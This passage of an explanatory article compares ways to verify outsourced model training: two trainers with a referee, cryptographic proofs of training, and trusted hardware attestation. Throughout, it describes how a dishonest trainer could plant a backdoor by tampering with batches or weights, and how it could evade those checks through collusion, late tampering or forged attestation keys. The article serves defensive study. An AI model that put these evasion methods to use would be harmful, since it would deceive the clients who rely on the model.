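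For $N=20$ this is 5.3%, and for $N=100$ it is 1%. But more checkpoints take more storage. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, Gensyn estimates a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100, counting only the weights, not the optimiser's running averages.

In the second phase, the trainers split step 5,273 into operations. A computational graph lists these operations and shows which ones use the results of others. It covers the model's answer, the gradients and the update of the weights and optimiser state. For each operation, both trainers record what it does, how it connects to the others, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. They put the records in an agreed order, and the referee looks for the first one that differs between the two trainers.

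In the first phase, the hash a trainer gave for this step was the root of a Merkle tree built from these same records. The referee recomputes the root, so a trainer can't present different records in the second phase.

The referee then has three cases to consider:

| What differs in the two records | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | It compares both records with the model that the client specified. |
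| The hash of an input | If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, it asks each trainer to prove with a Merkle path that the hash belongs there. If the input comes from an earlier operation, it looks up the output in that operation's record, which both trainers accept. |
| The hash of an output | It gets the inputs from the trainers and repeats the operation. |

B's extra applications change the output of the operation that loads the batch. The referee has the agreed data, so it can hash the correct batch and reject B without doing any training. If B had used the right batch but altered a gradient, the referee would have to repeat the operation that produced the gradient. If B had edited the finished weights, the dispute would end at step 8,000, where B would have to claim that honest training produced the edited weights.

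Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, according to Gensyn. The parties can also divide a large matrix multiplication further. Teutsch and Reitwießner give a method in which the judge checks only one multiplication and one addition. Take one entry of the product, where the row is $(2,3,4)$ and the column is $(5,1,2)$:

$$2\times5+3\times1+4\times2=21$$

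If the dishonest trainer claims 25, the honest one publishes the partial sums 0, 10, 13 and 21. The dishonest trainer must then point to a partial sum that doesn't follow from the one before. If it picks 13, the judge computes $10+3\times1$, gets 13 and rejects the claim. With floating-point numbers, this works only if everyone adds in the same order.

### The price of a second run

The client must pay for at least two complete runs, even if both trainers are honest. If one trainer is honest, the client catches a single tampered step in 8,000 with near certainty.

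Reproducible software adds to the cost. With RepOps, two runs of Llama-1B on A100 GPUs cost about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run, and two LoRA runs of Llama-8B cost about 4.5 times as much. On the slower T4, two runs of Llama-1B cost 9.5 times as much, just within the "less than an order of magnitude" that Gensyn gives for the total. These figures exclude the 5% for a dispute, which applies only if the trainers disagree.

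A client who can order the same type and number of GPUs from both trainers may not need RepOps. If deterministic settings slow training by only 2%, the two runs together cost about 2.04 times as much as one run without those settings. The referee would then also have to rent a GPU of that type for a short time, or simulate one. With or without RepOps, a second company receives a copy of the client's data.

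### When both trainers are dishonest

If every trainer is dishonest and all return different models, the referee can prove all but one wrong, and it accepts the remaining trainer's model. Suppose A tampers at step 3,000 and B at step 5,000, neither knowing about the other. Their runs first differ at step 3,000, which B computed correctly, so the referee rejects A and the client receives B's backdoor. A trainer who suspects that its rival is also cheating therefore does best to tamper as late as possible.

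The client can protect itself by checking the winner's model before accepting it. It could hire a third trainer to continue from the disputed step, then compare the result with B's. In this example, the third trainer would run 5,000 steps, which the client could pay for out of A's deposit.

Collusion is harder to deal with. If A and B agree to plant the same backdoor, their hashes match and nobody calls the referee. Gensyn says a working system would need a large supply of trainers who are unlikely to collude. The client can pick trainers at random and not tell them who else has the job, but two trainers who want to find each other could compare the specifications they received.

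A reward for informers may also help. If A can collect part of B's deposit by reporting the plot, B takes a risk by proposing it. The reward must be smaller than the deposit, because otherwise one person could register as both trainers, cheat under one name and profit by reporting it under the other. TrueBit pays those who find a real error at most half of the solver's deposit. But if one person controls both trainers and wants the backdoor accepted, nobody will report the plot. A bank can reduce this risk by checking who owns the two companies, but not in a market of anonymous suppliers.

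If two honest companies rent machines in the same data centre, one intruder or rogue technician might tamper with both runs in the same way. The client can require them to use data centres with different owners. This is easier if the software works across different chips, because only a few clouds may offer a particular type of GPU.

Both trainers may also use the same library. If somebody tampers with RepOps so that it changes certain gradients, both runs will contain the same change, and a referee who uses the library won't notice it. A second team could write its own version from an exact description of every operation, and the client could give one version to each trainer. This carries a risk for honest trainers. Teutsch and Reitwießner chose a simple processor design for TrueBit instead of the Intel design used in Quin because even a slight difference between two implementations could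 cost an honest participant its money. The client should first run both versions on a short sample job and investigate any mismatch.

The referee also can't find a backdoor that was already in the client's base model or data, because two honest trainers will reproduce it exactly.

### Paying people to look for errors

A second trainer who expects the first to be honest could skip training and copy the first one's answer. To prevent this, both usually commit to their results before either reveals anything. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) adds a "proof of independent execution". Each solver mixes its own secret into a snapshot of every step, combines the snapshots in a Merkle tree, and opens one at random. A solver who has seen only the other's final answer can't produce such a tree. The method wouldn't stop two trainers who share their checkpoints, because each could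 add its own secret to the same files.

Auditors need a different incentive from trainers, since nobody hires them to train a model. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that a flat fee for checking gives an auditor no reason to check carefully, while a reward for finding errors attracts nobody if errors almost never occur. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that even one honest person in a large anonymous network will check other people's work for free.

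TrueBit's answer is to create errors deliberately. About once in a thousand tasks, at random, the system requires the solver to submit a wrong answer, and whoever finds it wins a jackpot. The expected reward has to cover the cost of checking. If it costs €10,000 to repeat a training run, the jackpot must be at least

$$€10{,}000\times1{,}000=€10\text{ million}$$

The design also needs several people checking each task. Suppose there are $n$ tasks at a time and enough money for six checkers per task, and an attacker controls a sixth of the checkers. The remaining $5n$ choose tasks at random, so the chance that all of them miss the attacker's task is

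$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{5n}<e^{-5}\approx0.7\%$$

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that this level of checking raises the cost of a task by 500% to 5,000%. The bank's €10,000 job would cost an extra €50,000 to €500,000, so this scheme suits small computations much better than training.

An ordinary client has less need of a jackpot to motivate checking. The bank can pay both trainers for complete runs and has its own reason to want errors found. Teutsch and Reitwießner likewise expect people with a lot at stake to check results without a jackpot. The trainers still need to be paid for any hours they spend on a dispute, and the loser's deposit can cover that payment. Gensyn leaves the design of these payments to future work and suggests BoLD, a protocol for settling disputes on blockchains, as a possible model.

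### Use by late 2026

No commercial service appears to let clients order training from two companies and have a referee settle disagreements between them. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes Verde's deployment in Judge, a product in which AI models evaluate answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* explains that several untrusted providers run the same evaluation and that Verde finds the operation where their results diverge. An evaluation is much shorter than a training run and has no long sequence of weight updates, so this deployment tests only part of the protocol.

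Gensyn has a financial interest in the method's success. In December 2025 it began selling a token meant for payments and deposits on its network. It reported then that users had already trained more than two million models on a test version, which suggests the software is easy to use but is weak evidence of how trainers would behave with a client's money at stake. The company's first major application, Delphi, launched on its main network on 22 April 2026, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*.

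The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2026) gave its Best Poster Award in May to a follow-up by mostly the same team. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that Verde's referee must have the whole program and carry out large matrix multiplications, which makes the protocol hard to run directly on a blockchain. OPML, another system, breaks the disputed part into simple processor instructions that a blockchain can check. TAO does not require identical results. It narrows a dispute to one operation, then checks whether the difference is too large to come from rounding, using either a theoretical limit or a committee's measurements.

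Gensyn also proposes a version of Verde with only one full training run, in which a second company repeats one randomly chosen interval. With 20 intervals, this adds about 5% to the computation instead of 100%, but like other random audits, it will probably miss a trainer who tampers with a single interval.

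## Cryptographic proofs of training

With a proof of training, the client needs only one trainer and doesn't have to trust it. A referee, by contrast, can settle a dispute only if the client has paid for a second full run and at least one trainer was honest. The trainer trains the model and computes a proof, which can be as small as a few megabytes and take less than a second to check. If the trainer altered even one step in 10,000, it has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. Nobody has to repeat any of the training, but computing the proof takes far longer than the training.

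### What a proof establishes

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formalised the idea. The trainer publishes a commitment $c_D$ to the dataset and a commitment $c_M$ to the finished model, then proves that it knows a dataset $D$ matching $c_D$ and a model $M$ matching $c_M$, and that training on $D$ with the public algorithm and settings produces $M$. A client who supplied the data and received the weights must still check that both match the commitments.

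A proof of training is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation and quicker to check. It is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* criticizes the common practice of calling proofs "ZK" when they are only succinct. A bank that owns the data and receives the model needs only succinctness. It would also want zero-knowledge if its regulator or customers had to check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Neither property hides the bank's data from the trainer, but with a proof the bank doesn't have to show the data to a second trainer or an audit committee.

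### Turning a training step into equations

Most proof systems work in a finite field. In the simplest kind of field, the computer uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The trainer records every intermediate number in a training step, commits to them, and proves that they satisfy the equations defining the step. Most of these equations are sums of products from the model's matrix multiplications. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, lets a client check a very long sum with little work.

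Suppose the trainer claims that

$$2\times5+3\times1+4\times2+1\times3=24$$

The two parties label the four terms 00, 01, 10 and 11. They then write the left-hand factors (2, 3, 4, 1) and the right-hand factors (5, 1, 2, 3) as formulas that give the correct factor at each label:

$$a(x,y)=2+2x+y-4xy,\qquad b(x,y)=5-3x-4y+5xy$$

The trainer adds up $a(x,y)\,b(x,y)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$, leaves $x$ open, and sends the result:

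$$g(x)=13+8x-10x^2$$

The client checks that $g(0)+g(1)=13+11=24$. It then picks a random value for $x$, say 3, which gives $g(3)=-53$. The trainer now sends

$$h(y)=a(3,y)\,b(3,y)=-32+132y-121y^2$$

The client checks that $h(0)+h(1)=-32-21=-53$ and picks a random $y$, say 2, which gives $h(2)=-252$. The only multiplication left is $a(3,2)\times b(3,2)=-14\times18=-252$, which matches $h(2)$. The trainer supplies the values $-14$ and $18$ with a short proof that they agree with its commitments.

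If the trainer had claimed 25, it would have needed to send a false $g$. Two different quadratics are equal at no more than two points, so a random $x$ almost certainly leaves the trainer with another false claim to defend in the next round. The last multiplication then shows that the claim is false. Real systems pick the random values from an enormous field. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for LoRA fine-tuning later renamed VeriLoRA, uses a field with about $2^{254}$ elements. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The parties don't have to exchange messages, because the trainer can derive each "random" value from a hash of everything it has committed to so far.

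### Functions and fractions that don't fit

Language models also use functions that additions and multiplications can't easily express, such as the exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The usual solution is a public table of permitted inputs and outputs. The trainer encodes each input–output pair as one number and proves that all its numbers $s_i$ appear among the table's entries $t_j$. If entry $t_j$ occurs $m_j$ times, then

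$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\beta+s_i}=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{\beta+t_j}$$

for a random $\beta$ that the trainer learns only after committing. If the table holds 1, 2 and 3 and the trainer used 1, 3 and 3, both sides are $1/(\beta+1)+2/(\beta+3)$. A forbidden value of 5 would add $1/(\beta+5)$ to the left side, and the right side could match that only for a few unlucky values of $\beta$.

The tables have to stay small. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries, so they split each softmax input into five parts, look up the exponential of each part and multiply the results. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured proofs for running four language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

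Fractions are awkward too, because finite fields have no rounding. Proof systems therefore use fixed-point numbers, storing 1.37 as 1,370 thousandths. Multiplying that by 2,500 thousandths gives 3,425,000 millionths, so the trainer has to drop three digits to get back to thousandths. It must do this after every multiplication and prove each time that the result is correct.

A careless design also lets a trainer cheat by making numbers wrap around. Suppose the field has 101 elements and the trainer has to divide 10 by 3, ignoring the remainder. If the proof requires only that $3q+r=10$ with $r$ between 0 and 2, the trainer can claim that $q=37$, because $3\times37=111$, which leaves 10 after division by 101. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) identifies security gaps in earlier proofs of training and adds range checks that rule out this kind of wraparound. Its own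 system covers XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees from tabular data such as loan applications.

Fixed-point training gives the same weights on any chip, but it reduces model quality somewhat. Melissaris and colleagues kept accuracy within 1% of ordinary XGBoost's. In the language-model experiments of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%.

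But the proof then covers a fixed-point run, and a trainer who used ordinary GPU arithmetic will have slightly different weights. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) consider this mismatch unacceptable for verifying training, because they want to establish which operations the GPUs performed. That matters to a government checking how a company used its chips, but a client who only wants a good model can ask for the fixed-point weights and test their accuracy.

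### Joining the proofs of successive steps

If the trainer proves each step separately, the client must check that every step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Liao and colleagues' system produces a separate set of proofs for each step. Checking one step took 1.87 seconds for a model with three billion parameters, so checking 10,000 steps would take 5.2 hours. The commitments take up 136 megabytes per step, or about 1.4 terabytes for all 10,000 steps if the trainer sends all of them at every step.

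Recursion avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that it did the check correctly. The proof $\pi_t$ for step $t$ establishes two things:

$$\Theta_t=\mathrm{Update}(\Theta_{t-1},\text{batch}_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Check}(\pi_{t-1})=\text{accept}$$

The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and the client can discard the others. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built the Kaizen system on this principle in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Its proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. Proving that a proof passes takes a lot of computation, and much of their work went into reducing it. Kaizen is 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and needs less than a two-hundredth of the memory.

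### What 10,000 steps would take

General-purpose proof systems were too slow to be practical for neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) cites an estimate that one proof about VGG16, an image classifier, would take more than a decade. Specialised systems have since cut the time needed to prove a training step to minutes or seconds.

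Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data that the trainer could reuse for other models. Ordinary training took about one second. (It took 11.5 seconds in the finite field, so most of the extra time came from the cryptography.)

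Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen takes 22 minutes per step of 16 images on VGG-11, another image classifier, with ten million parameters. Later papers often give 15 minutes. That figure probably comes from a later version of the paper, for which Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds for proving and 218 seconds for the commitments. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the network is a simplified, smaller VGG-11.

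*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced the time to 70.1 seconds per step for a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, an older type of language model. The table shows each published rate multiplied by 10,000.

| System | Job | Time to prove one step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes | 153 days |
| *SUMMER* | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 seconds | 8 days |
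| *zkLoRA* | LoRA fine-tuning, 3 billion parameters | 278 seconds | 32 days |
| *zkLoRA* | LoRA fine-tuning, 13 billion parameters (OPT-13B) | 803 seconds | 93 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA fine-tuning, 2,048 word fragments per step | 17–31 seconds | 1.9–3.6 days |

At the best of these rates, a 10,000-step fine-tuning run needs two to four days of proving, and joining the step proofs may take longer still. The jobs in the table are quite different, so it doesn't show steady progress on one task. The *zkLoRA* figures include the commitments and cover a single training example per step on one A100 GPU, so a normal batch would take longer. For Kaizen, 10,000 steps of 16 images are only about three passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

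A trainer can shorten the wait by using more machines. Once training is over, it knows the weights at every step, so it can prove many steps at the same time and join the proofs afterwards. With 100 machines, the two to four days would become less than an hour, but the client would pay for the same amount of computing.

In early 2025, Gensyn estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. The overhead is probably lower for the newest systems. An ordinary LoRA step with one example on a three-billion-parameter model should take less than a second on an A100, while the proof takes 278 seconds. Even so, the bank's €10,000 job would cost millions of euros to prove. Two trainers and a referee could check it instead for a little over €20,000 on matching GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found their replay method about 220 times more efficient than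 Kaizen on the same task.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the trainer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. In their plan, the trainer hashes intermediate results during training. An auditor later picks some steps, the trainer repeats them on its own GPUs, and a proof covers a random sample of the operations in the GPUs' own number formats. They hope to have a working version within about three years. The savings come from checking only some of the steps, so an audit can miss tampering in the others.

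### Could a backdoored model pass?

Researchers use the term "proof of training" for quite different claims. The protocols from Garg, Abbaszadeh, Liao and their colleagues all let a trainer prove that it executed every step as specified. A backdoored model can still pass this check if the backdoor comes from something the proof takes as given, such as the data, the base model or random numbers that the trainer chose.

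The proofs in Liao and colleagues' protocol cover the model's answers, the gradients and the weight updates, but not how the trainer picked the examples for each batch. A trainer could therefore pick batches that plant a backdoor, as Shumailov and colleagues did, and still prove that every update was computed correctly. The client can prevent this by checking each step's committed batch against the agreed order. If the client has fixed everything in the specification, a backdoor can enter the model only through the client's own data, its base model, or a flaw in the proof system or its code.

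Melissaris and colleagues prove the same claim for XGBoost without repeating the training inside the proof. They run each example through the finished trees, then confirm that every split was the best one available at that point. The proof passes only if these are exactly the trees the algorithm would have built from the data. The version they cover makes no random choices, so the trainer has no seed or example order to manipulate.

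However, a client with the data can usually train a model this simple itself. Garg and colleagues' logistic regression took a second to train. Proofs for such models are more useful to people who can't see the data, such as a regulator checking the bank's loan model.

A different claim is that the final weights are close to the best possible ones. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) takes this approach for models whose loss is convex, which means roughly that it has the shape of a bowl. Logistic regression is one example. Suppose the loss $L$ includes the usual penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$. The bowl then has a single lowest point $\Theta^*$, and

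$$\lVert\Theta-\Theta^*\rVert\leq\frac{\lVert\nabla L(\Theta)\rVert}{\lambda}$$

A proof that the gradient is small on the agreed data therefore shows that the weights are close to $\Theta^*$, whatever method, random seed or number of training steps the trainer used.

This claim limits how far a backdoor can shift the model's scores from those of the optimal model. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a gradient of norm 0.0001, the weights are within 0.01 of the optimum. If the bank rejects any application whose feature vector has a norm above 10, the model's score for any other application differs from the optimal model's by at most $0.01\times10=0.1$. The estimated probability that the loan is good then differs by at most 2.5 percentage points, whatever trigger the application contains. The optimal model could still have a backdoor if the data were poisoned.

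The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, whose loss has many low points, including some with a backdoor. PAC verification wouldn't rule these out either, because it limits only the average error.

Liang and colleagues prove a much weaker claim, that a committed model reaches a stated loss on text that an auditor picks after the commitment. The proof covers only a run of the finished model, so the work needed to produce it doesn't depend on the length of the training. They estimate from measurements of the individual operations that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus the time for the commitments. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

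A backdoored model can satisfy this claim as easily as it passes a test on held-out data. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin. A client who has the weights can measure the loss directly and doesn't need the proof.

The proof is more useful if the trainer keeps the weights and answers the client's questions through an interface. The client then knows that the committed model achieved the stated loss, but the trainer could still use a different model to answer later questions. Ruling that out would require a separate proof for every answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a proving time of up to 15 minutes for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and a language model needs a new run for each word fragment it writes.

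## Training inside trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of training for the bank's €10,000 job would cost millions of euros. Trusted hardware is much cheaper, because the chips do the training at close to normal speed and sign a short statement about the program they started. But the bank has to trust the companies that made the chips and everyone with physical access to the chips.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. For training, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a cloud company runs many on one server under a supervising program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read and change anything in a virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine uses a processor feature, such as Intel's TDX or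 AMD's SEV-SNP, to prevent this.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose the bank hires a trainer to fine-tune a language model on its loan files, using a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The two parties first agree on an image, a file that contains the firmware, the operating system and the training program.

When the server loads this image, a small separate processor on the AMD chip measures it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that it hashes the memory one page (a small fixed-size block) at a time:

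$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1}\,\|\,H(p_i)\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,s_i\big)$$

Here $m_{i-1}$ is the result so far, $p_i$ is the content of the next page, $a_i$ is its address, and $s_i$ is its type and access permissions. The last result is called the measurement. The bank can compute it in advance from its own copy of the image. Changing one byte or loading two pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

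The small processor also creates an encryption key for this virtual machine and never exposes it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. If the hypervisor swaps one page for another or restores an old one, the hardware detects it. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off, in which case the bank gets no model.

The GPU needs a separate check because the host decides which GPU to attach. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU starts in a confidential mode that accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. It then agrees on a secret key with the driver inside the virtual machine and supplies its own signed report. Training programs can run on the GPU only after this report passes the check. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange and tag each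 message so that any alteration can be detected.

The bank now asks for proof, a step called attestation. It sends a random number to the virtual machine, where the program creates a new pair of keys and requests a report from the small processor. The program can fill in 64 bytes of the report, enough for the bank's random number and a hash of the new public key. The small processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD put into the chip during manufacture.

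| What the bank checks | What a match is meant to establish |
|---|---|
| The signature, using AMD's certificates | A genuine AMD chip produced the report |
| The measurement | The virtual machine started from the agreed image |
| The security settings | Debug mode is off and the firmware is recent enough |
| The random number | The report is new and not a copy of an old one |
| The hash of the public key | The matching private key is inside this virtual machine |
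| The GPU's report | The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode |

The bank encrypts its loan files with the public key and sends them only if everything matches. When training ends, the program can hash the final weights together with the data and settings, put the result into the 64 bytes, and request a second report. The bank can then check that the delivered model came from this run. The program has to include this step because the chip doesn't do it automatically.

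### What attestation leaves to the client

Attestation proves which code the machine loaded and on what kind of hardware, but not that the code is any good. Asad and colleagues point out that the chip will report the measurement of a backdoored image without any sign of a problem. Somebody the bank trusts therefore has to read the training program before the bank accepts its measurement. If the trainer wants to keep the program secret, an auditing program could inspect it inside trusted hardware, as *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes.

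The measurement also covers only the start of the run, not files that the virtual machine later reads from a disk or code that it downloads. The agreed image should therefore check the hash of everything it loads and give the trainer no way to log in. Otherwise the trainer could log in after the bank had approved the report and add a few thousand applications for amounts ending in 37 cents without invalidating the report.

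The client is still responsible for the data, the base model and the random seed, as it is with replay or a cryptographic proof. But the run doesn't need to be reproducible, because nobody has to repeat it.

### What protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same training jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With protection, 16-bit training of a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer. The extra time came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange at every step, and the arithmetic was no slower.

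Training the same model with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer with protection than without it. Encryption doesn't get faster when the arithmetic does, so it takes up a larger share of each step. On this server, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so a client would have no reason to choose it.

An earlier study gives a much worse picture. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, looked at data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and they all combine their gradients. If $n$ GPUs combine gradients in $k$ batches per training step, the number of encryption and decryption operations for each GPU is

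$$4k(n-1)$$

For ResNet-50 on four GPUs, $k$ is 5 and the total is 60. For GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, $k$ is 142 and the total is 1,704.

| Job | GPUs | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |
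| GPT-2-XL, standard settings | 4, emulated protection | 41.6 times |
| GPT-2-XL, gradients combined in fewer, larger batches | 4, emulated protection | 3.03 times |
| GPT-2-XL, weights divided between the GPUs | 2, emulated protection | 1.21 times |

The B200 figures are a better guide for a client in late 2026 than those of Lee and colleagues. When they ran their experiments, NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption programs to imitate it. They checked these programs against a real H100, but only one, so the check did not cover the exchange of gradients between GPUs. Each GPU also processed just one GPT-2-XL example per step, which left little computation relative to the encryption overhead. Their results still show that how a job divides its work among GPUs can greatly affect the overhead.

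*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection reduced the output of two already trained language models on a single H100 by 17.7% and 21.1%. Training makes different demands on the hardware, so these figures are only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

At the same hourly price, the bank's €10,000 job would cost about €11,300 on the B200 server. Many fine-tuning jobs would fit on such a machine. The education start-up's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the eight GPUs have more than 1,400 gigabytes of usable memory. Jobs that need several servers are harder to protect. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so the data have to take a slower route through the processor. They didn't measure how much time this adds.

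Security also depends on the GPU generation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted in eight-GPU mode. The newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, encrypt it.

Lee and colleagues write that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer confidential virtual machines, and they name Azure as the one that had also begun to offer them with protected GPUs. In May 2025, Google announced machines with protected H100s for training and inference, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

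### When the trainer owns the machine

These protections are mainly meant to stop someone who controls the server's software, but a hired trainer may also own the server and keep it in its own building. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on current chips, as another group had shown a year earlier.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to prevent such physical attacks, which they consider out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the 2025 research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for not planning a fix. AMD did start releasing fixes for a different physical-access flaw in December 2025, as an extra precaution. The attack in the 2025 research also affected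 NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. In its August 2025 white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". But Asad and colleagues think the research confirms that the manufacturers were right to treat physical attacks as out of scope. In their view, a client has to trust a cloud company to guard its machines, even though the client doesn't have to trust the company's hypervisor.

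The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers or a rogue administrator working remotely. It is much less reasonable if the trainer owns the server, because the trainer the bank suspects then has physical access to the hardware. A valid attestation report from such a trainer is weak evidence that it trained the model honestly.

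The bank must also consider that even a lazy trainer might find it worth the effort to forge a report. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attestation key taken from a single GPU is enough to leave clients with no protection. The trainer could reuse that key for one client after another and save computing costs on every job.

The simplest remedy is to run the training on a machine the trainer doesn't control. *Attestable Audit* recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. The trainer would supply the training program and expertise, and the bank would rent the server.

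The bank then has to make sure the report comes from that server. An ordinary report identifies the chip but not the building it is in, and a dishonest trainer could present a report signed with a key taken from its own machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a client checks a legitimate server but is connected to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

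Newer proposals are meant to establish who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds an organisation's endorsement to the chip's report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes other work that links the report to evidence that the server is a specific registered machine in a secured data centre. Until such evidence is widely available, the bank could ask the cloud company to confirm the chip's identifier.

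### Compared with one honest auditor

A client who uses trusted hardware depends on the processor maker, the GPU maker and the host all protecting their keys and machines, and on their firmware having no serious flaws. This is hard for outsiders to judge. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers have used firmware flaws to forge reports on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips.

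With refereed delegation, only one of the companies that repeat the job has to be honest. Suppose the processor maker, the GPU maker and the host each have a 2% chance of failing the bank, independently of one another. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1-0.98^3\approx5.9\%$$

In the earlier example, which used invented percentages, each trainer had a 10% chance of being dishonest, but the risk with two trainers and a referee was only 1%. Adding a third trainer reduces the risk further, whereas adding another company to the hardware chain increases it. A second protected server wouldn't help much if it had the same flawed chips as the first.

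With the honest auditor, though, the bank would pay a little over €20,000 for two complete runs on matching GPUs, compared with about €11,300 for one protected run. The auditor also needs a copy of the loan files, while trusted hardware is designed to hide them even from the company that runs the server.

The two approaches also differ in what the client can check if it becomes suspicious later. If somebody discovers in 2028 that an attestation key had leaked, the bank can no longer tell whether a report signed with that key in 2026 was genuine. If it kept the full specification, the data and the trainer's checkpoints, it can still hire a new auditor to repeat the run. A bank that uses trusted hardware can make a later rerun possible by also writing a reproducible specification and having the training program save hashed checkpoints.

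## Jobs that cannot be fully specified or replayed

Every training-run check described so far compares the run with a specification the client set in advance. Many jobs don't fit this pattern. The client may not know what to specify, may unknowingly specify bad data or a bad starting model, or may never receive the weights. In reinforcement learning, most of the training data doesn't exist until the run produces it.

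### When the provider is also the expert

Suppose the bank has 50,000 old loan applications but no machine-learning staff. It asks a consultancy for a classifier that gets at least 92% of applications right. The consultancy tries dozens of architectures, buys extra credit data and delivers the best model it finds. The bank and the consultancy never agreed on a specific training run, so an auditor has none to compare with this one. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder than outsourcing only the computation, and they leave it to future work.

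The bank can still separate the choice of recipe from the final run. When the consultancy finishes experimenting, it writes a complete specification, including hashes of the data it bought, and commits to it. The bank then supplies a fresh random seed, and the consultancy or another company trains the final model under one of the earlier checks. Nobody has to check the dozens of experiments, because only the recipe carries over from them.

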